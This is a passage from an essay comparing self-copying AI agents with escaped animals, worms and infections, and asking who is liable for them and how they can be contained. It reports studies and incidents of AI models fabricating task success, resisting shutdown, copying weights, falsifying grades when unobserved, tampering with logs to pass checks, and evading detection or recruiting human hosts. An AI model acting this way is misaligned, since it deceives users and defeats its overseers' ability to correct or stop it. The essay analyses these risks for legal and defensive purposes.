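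If agents paid their own costs, their number would instead be limited by how much customers spent. If people spent $36,000 a day on cheap translation and each agent paid $36 a day in rent, that spending could support at most 1,000 agents. Extra copies would only divide the same income, and some would run out of money.

If a smaller model were capable enough and needed 8 boxes instead of 15, the ceiling on hijacked devices would rise from 133,000 to 250,000. Security measures would lower it. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on household devices, and Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers whose devices are infected and limit their access, as some did against Mirai. If groups of 15 couldn't replace a lost box, disconnecting one box in twenty every five days would be enough to make the population shrink. If a capable model fitted on a single box, providers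 would have to disconnect half of the infected boxes every five days.

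## Where copying and planning break the comparison

Catching an escaped dog ends the danger from that dog, and most rules on escaped animals are written on that assumption. A farmer can pen stray cattle because each animal has one body, in one place at a time. An AI agent that copies itself may be running on a thousand machines, and stopping it on one of them leaves the other copies running.

### Catching a thousand copies

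Suppose a search has a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping any given copy. Such a search would almost always catch a single runaway. With 1,000 copies, it would miss ten on average. If it succeeds or fails independently with each copy, its chance of catching them all is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching every copy, the search could afford to miss only about one in 100,000.

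A thousand loose cattle would give the same figures, but the ten left over would take years to become a large herd again, and one alone never would. A single leftover copy of an agent could produce more copies by itself, and if copies doubled every five days, ten would become 1,000 again in 33 days. The timing of the next search therefore matters. An immediate second search would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching all the survivors of the first, but the chance would fall to about 38 per cent if each survivor had made nine more copies by then.

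Exact copies have identical files, so a method that recognises one may recognise them all. In the extreme case, the search would have a 99 per cent chance of catching every copy and a 1 per cent chance of catching none. The average number of survivors would still be ten, but most defenders would much prefer this to a search with an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each copy. They should therefore look for something that all the copies share, such as the file of weights or a service they all need. Copies that had altered their own files could still escape detection.

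It would also be hard to know when to stop searching for copies of an AI agent. The owner of a lost dog knows that one dog is missing. Unless somebody had recorded how many copies there were, a search that found nothing might mean that none were left or that the rest were well hidden. Florida's python hunters face the same uncertainty when they find no snakes.

An agent's copies can be in different countries. In Air and colleagues' chain of copies, the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Animal law is mostly local. An English farmer may hold stray livestock because they are on his land, and the American exception for native animals depends on which animals already live nearby. These rules help little when an agent from Leeds has a copy in Finland that steals from someone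 in Canada.

Shutting down a server stops the copy of an AI system running on it, and defenders who stopped copies faster than the remaining ones replaced them would eventually stop them all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, therefore goes a little too far in concluding that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably.

### Which copy is the animal

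Suppose the accountants' agent copies itself onto a server in Finland, and the copy defrauds a shop while the original goes on preparing payments in the office. Under the English Act, the firm is the keeper only of what it owns or possesses. The firm has never possessed the copy, and if another company published the weights, the firm may not own the copy either.

The firm should still answer for the copy, because it set up the agent that made the copy, and WOAH's rule for puppies would have the same result. Another firm running the same published model wouldn't be responsible. But the rule would be much more burdensome for operators than for dog owners, because an agent could have 1,000 descendants that its operator doesn't know about. A legislature might limit liability, but only for operators who had tried to stop their agents starting copies.

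According to Justinian's textbook of Roman law, a swarm of bees that left its hive still belonged to the hive's owner while he could see it and easily chase it. The law could treat the many bees as one thing because they fly together, but copies of an agent don't need to stay together.

*How to Count AIs* suggests grouping AI agents by their goals. It imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are happy as long as one succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. A court would have to punish the twins separately if they were indifferent to each other, and together if they were cooperating.

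Whether copies of a model treat each other as one agent may depend on training. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five published models on short dialogues that expressed no wishes or intentions. Each version learned that "I" meant the model's weights, one running process, or a goal. Before this training, the models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1 per cent of answers. Afterwards, the versions that identified with their weights did so 70 per cent of the time, and those that identified with the running process never did.

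The training also changed what the models would agree to. In hypothetical written scenarios, Hao and Ho proposed shutting a model down and giving its work to an identical copy. The original models approved 47 per cent of the time, and the versions that identified with their weights approved 74 per cent. Those versions approved only 18 per cent of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model.

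If agents behave like this in practice, an agent's surrender would mean less than a dog's, because the agent might let its operator stop it if it knew of a copy elsewhere. Similarly, *How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. A court also couldn't find out how many agents there were by asking them, since their answer would depend on their training.

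The article proposes to avoid the counting with a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. Only actions that carried the company's digital certificate would count as its own, so a victim would sue one company however many copies had acted. This could suit agents that trade openly, because customers could refuse to deal with an agent that had no certificate, but it wouldn't help the Finnish shop if the copy stole instead of trading.

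A victim may sometimes be unable to show which copy did the harm. The article mentions a Brazilian paternity dispute in which a DNA test couldn't identify which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. A court could similarly make two firms pay if they ran identical agents and one of the agents had certainly caused the loss. Courts would rarely need to do this, because copies use different machines and accounts, whose records will often show which copy acted.

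### What one copy reveals about the rest

Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one firm reports that its agent used a password it came across, that is some warning to every firm with an agent built on that model. Under the American standard, a well-publicised incident might put all of those firms on notice, while the English standard would still protect a firm that hadn't heard about it.

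The firms would learn how often such agents misbehave, but they couldn't be sure from that what any one agent will do. Many of the agents that used the message board in July didn't join the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues quote one that refused to take part and called another agent's conduct malicious.

A low rate of misbehaviour matters most to whoever runs the most copies of an agent. The accountants may never see a rare fault that a company running a million copies sees every day. That company could hardly claim, as an animal's owner might, that it didn't know of the danger.

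Copies can also share what they learn. Wijk and colleagues report that in July, agents developed a cheat within four hours that worked across the hacking exercises. To get it past the marking program, the agents tried to tamper with logs, among other things. A dog that learns to lift a latch can show the trick only to dogs near it. If an agent has been reading other agents' notes, an operator who tested it last month may know little about what it can do now.

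Copying also helps the people in control. A vet can examine and treat a dog that has turned savage, but this won't change any other dog. A developer that finds a fault in one copy of a model can rerun the model in the same situation hundreds of times, retrain it and replace every copy the developer still runs.

Before fixing a fault, the developer has to find its cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Escaped copies would still have the fault, but defenders who understood it might be able to use it to recognise the copies.

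### What agents have done in tests

McKenzie Duncan, the silver fox, had his owner's tattoo in his ears when he died. He couldn't have removed it and didn't know that it identified him. An escaped agent might delete its own label, pay for the server it runs on, persuade somebody to look after it, or tell the authorities that it hadn't escaped. Nobody knows how much of this today's agents would do, but tests show some of the behaviour they would need.

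*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday errands in simulated apps, with difficulties such as a damaged file or a conflicting order from someone in authority. In one errand, the agent had to forward a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own file, gave it the label's filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

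The rate of misleading reports ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because one of the nine models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also the judge. Most of the misleading reports claimed successes the agents hadn't had, which is quite different from agents hiding where they came from.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes behavior closer to an escape. It tested whether models would protect another model after learning that they had dealt with it before. All the models tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did so in some runs. They introduced errors into their work, changed settings to prevent a shutdown, or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*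 (2026) that the prompt didn't mention protecting the other model. Fortune also describes models that pretended to grade others accurately when they thought people were watching, and falsified the scores when they thought nobody was.

These were artificial situations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for strategic deception and for self-preservation "weakly plausible", and the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies of replication had conflicting results. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

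Their review covers models that are now out of date. The Hugging Face attack adds some of the realism the review lacks, since the agents broke into a real company. But none of this evidence comes from an agent that had permanently escaped its operator's control.

### Rules that planning upsets

Under the English Act, a court considers whether an animal's behaviour is normal for its species. *AgentDecept* suggests that there is no normal rate of deception for AI agents in general, so a court would have to look at each model. Even a single model's behaviour can vary a great deal. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after receiving an order at the start. When they ran the tasks again with the order arriving two steps later, the model misled the user in only 12 of 23 cases. Some of the fall may be chance, because they reran only tasks in which it had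 already misled the user.

The Act allows for such variation because it covers behaviour that is normal only in particular circumstances, like the Henleys' horses bolting. It is less suited to an agent that behaves better when it thinks somebody is watching, since a horse bolts whether or not its owner is watching. An operator who had watched such an agent for a year might honestly believe that it was safe, so the usual evidence of what a keeper knew would be much less useful.

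The Act also assumes that a person decides to take in a stray. Suppose the Finnish copy writes to a student, claims to be a small software company and offers her €150 a month to keep a computer plugged in at home. She agrees, and now has the agent in her possession. She can't rely on the protection for people who take in an animal to prevent damage or return it, because she doesn't know she has taken in a stray. If she counts as its new keeper, the accountants stop being responsible for it because their own agent lied to her.

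A law for agents should therefore say that nobody becomes an agent's keeper without knowing that the agent exists. The student could fairly be held responsible if she kept taking the money after she found out.

Under the English rule for stray horses, the owner has a short time to claim the animal. Unlike a horse, an agent with money and a convincing email address might claim itself by posing as its owner. A cloud company that froze an agent would therefore have to check that whoever claimed it was a real person with a right to it.

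### Cuckoos and knotweed

Defenders of the animal comparison can reply that animals also deceive others and learn people's habits. A cuckoo lays its eggs in another bird's nest, and the deceived parents feed the chick. Foxes learn which night people put out their rubbish. ICAM's abandoned puppy finds a new keeper by charming the neighbours. Plants can copy themselves, too. Japanese knotweed in Britain is largely a single clone, and a small piece of root left in the soil can grow into a new plant. A gardener who digs out 99 per cent of it has much the same problem as the people searching for 1,000 copies of the software.

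The reply is right about copying but weaker about planning. Each generation of cuckoos uses much the same trick, so a naturalist who understands it can predict what the next cuckoo will do. An agent could change its approach from person to person, telling the student one story and her neighbour another. It could also learn the rules on liability by reading the Animals Act, while the puppy doesn't know that being adopted changes who is liable for its bites.

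Most of the living things that multiply fastest have no keeper. AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers compared a self-copying AI model to a slowly multiplying swarm of fruit flies, and nobody is responsible for wild fruit flies. Most animals that have keepers, such as dogs and cattle, are large, breed slowly and are easy to count, though bees are an exception. Those traits are partly why the law can assign each animal to a person.

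### Worms and infections

A computer worm looks like a better comparison for copying. Boudry calls viruses and worms a "natural experiment" because they have been loose since the 1980s, there are now billions of machines for them to infect, and neither they nor the defenders have won. On this view, people should expect a permanent nuisance and spend more effort closing the weaknesses that let copies in than hunting for each copy.

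But ordinary worms don't plan. Air and colleagues expect an AI worm to find new weaknesses on unfamiliar systems and adapt as defenders respond, so the history of worms may make the problem look easier than it would be.

Infections are also a good comparison for agents that copy themselves. Health officials don't have to find every case of a disease, as long as each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. A reader of Boudry's essay adds that natural selection favours viruses that spread, and that harming the host often hinders spreading, so diseases tend to be worst when they have just moved to a new host species. By the same reasoning, agents hiding on people's devices would do best by causing little trouble. That is some reassurance about their everyday behaviour, but an agent that can plan might do serious harm for reasons unrelated to spreading.

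Neither the comparison with flu nor the one with computer worms has a place for the keeper. Flu has no owner. A worm usually has an author, but that author is a criminal who released it on purpose. Air and colleagues distinguish AI worms that people release deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and the worm comparison fits the first group much better. Deliberate releases may be the more urgent problem. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told AFP that people using AI to improve their hacking are currently a bigger threat than AI systems going rogue.

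The accountants didn't release anything on purpose, so they would probably be innocent under a law designed for worms. A law designed for infections would deal only with stopping the spread. A keeper's rule can make them pay, even though they meant no harm, because they chose to run an agent they knew had a dangerous habit.

Officials can treat rabies as an infection and still hold a dog's owner responsible. They can trace the people and animals a rabid dog has bitten and vaccinate other dogs nearby without first finding out who owns them, and the rabid dog's owner may still have to pay for the bites. Similarly, a cloud company could stop every copy of an agent it found before knowing whose they were, as long as it kept the records that might show who started the first one.
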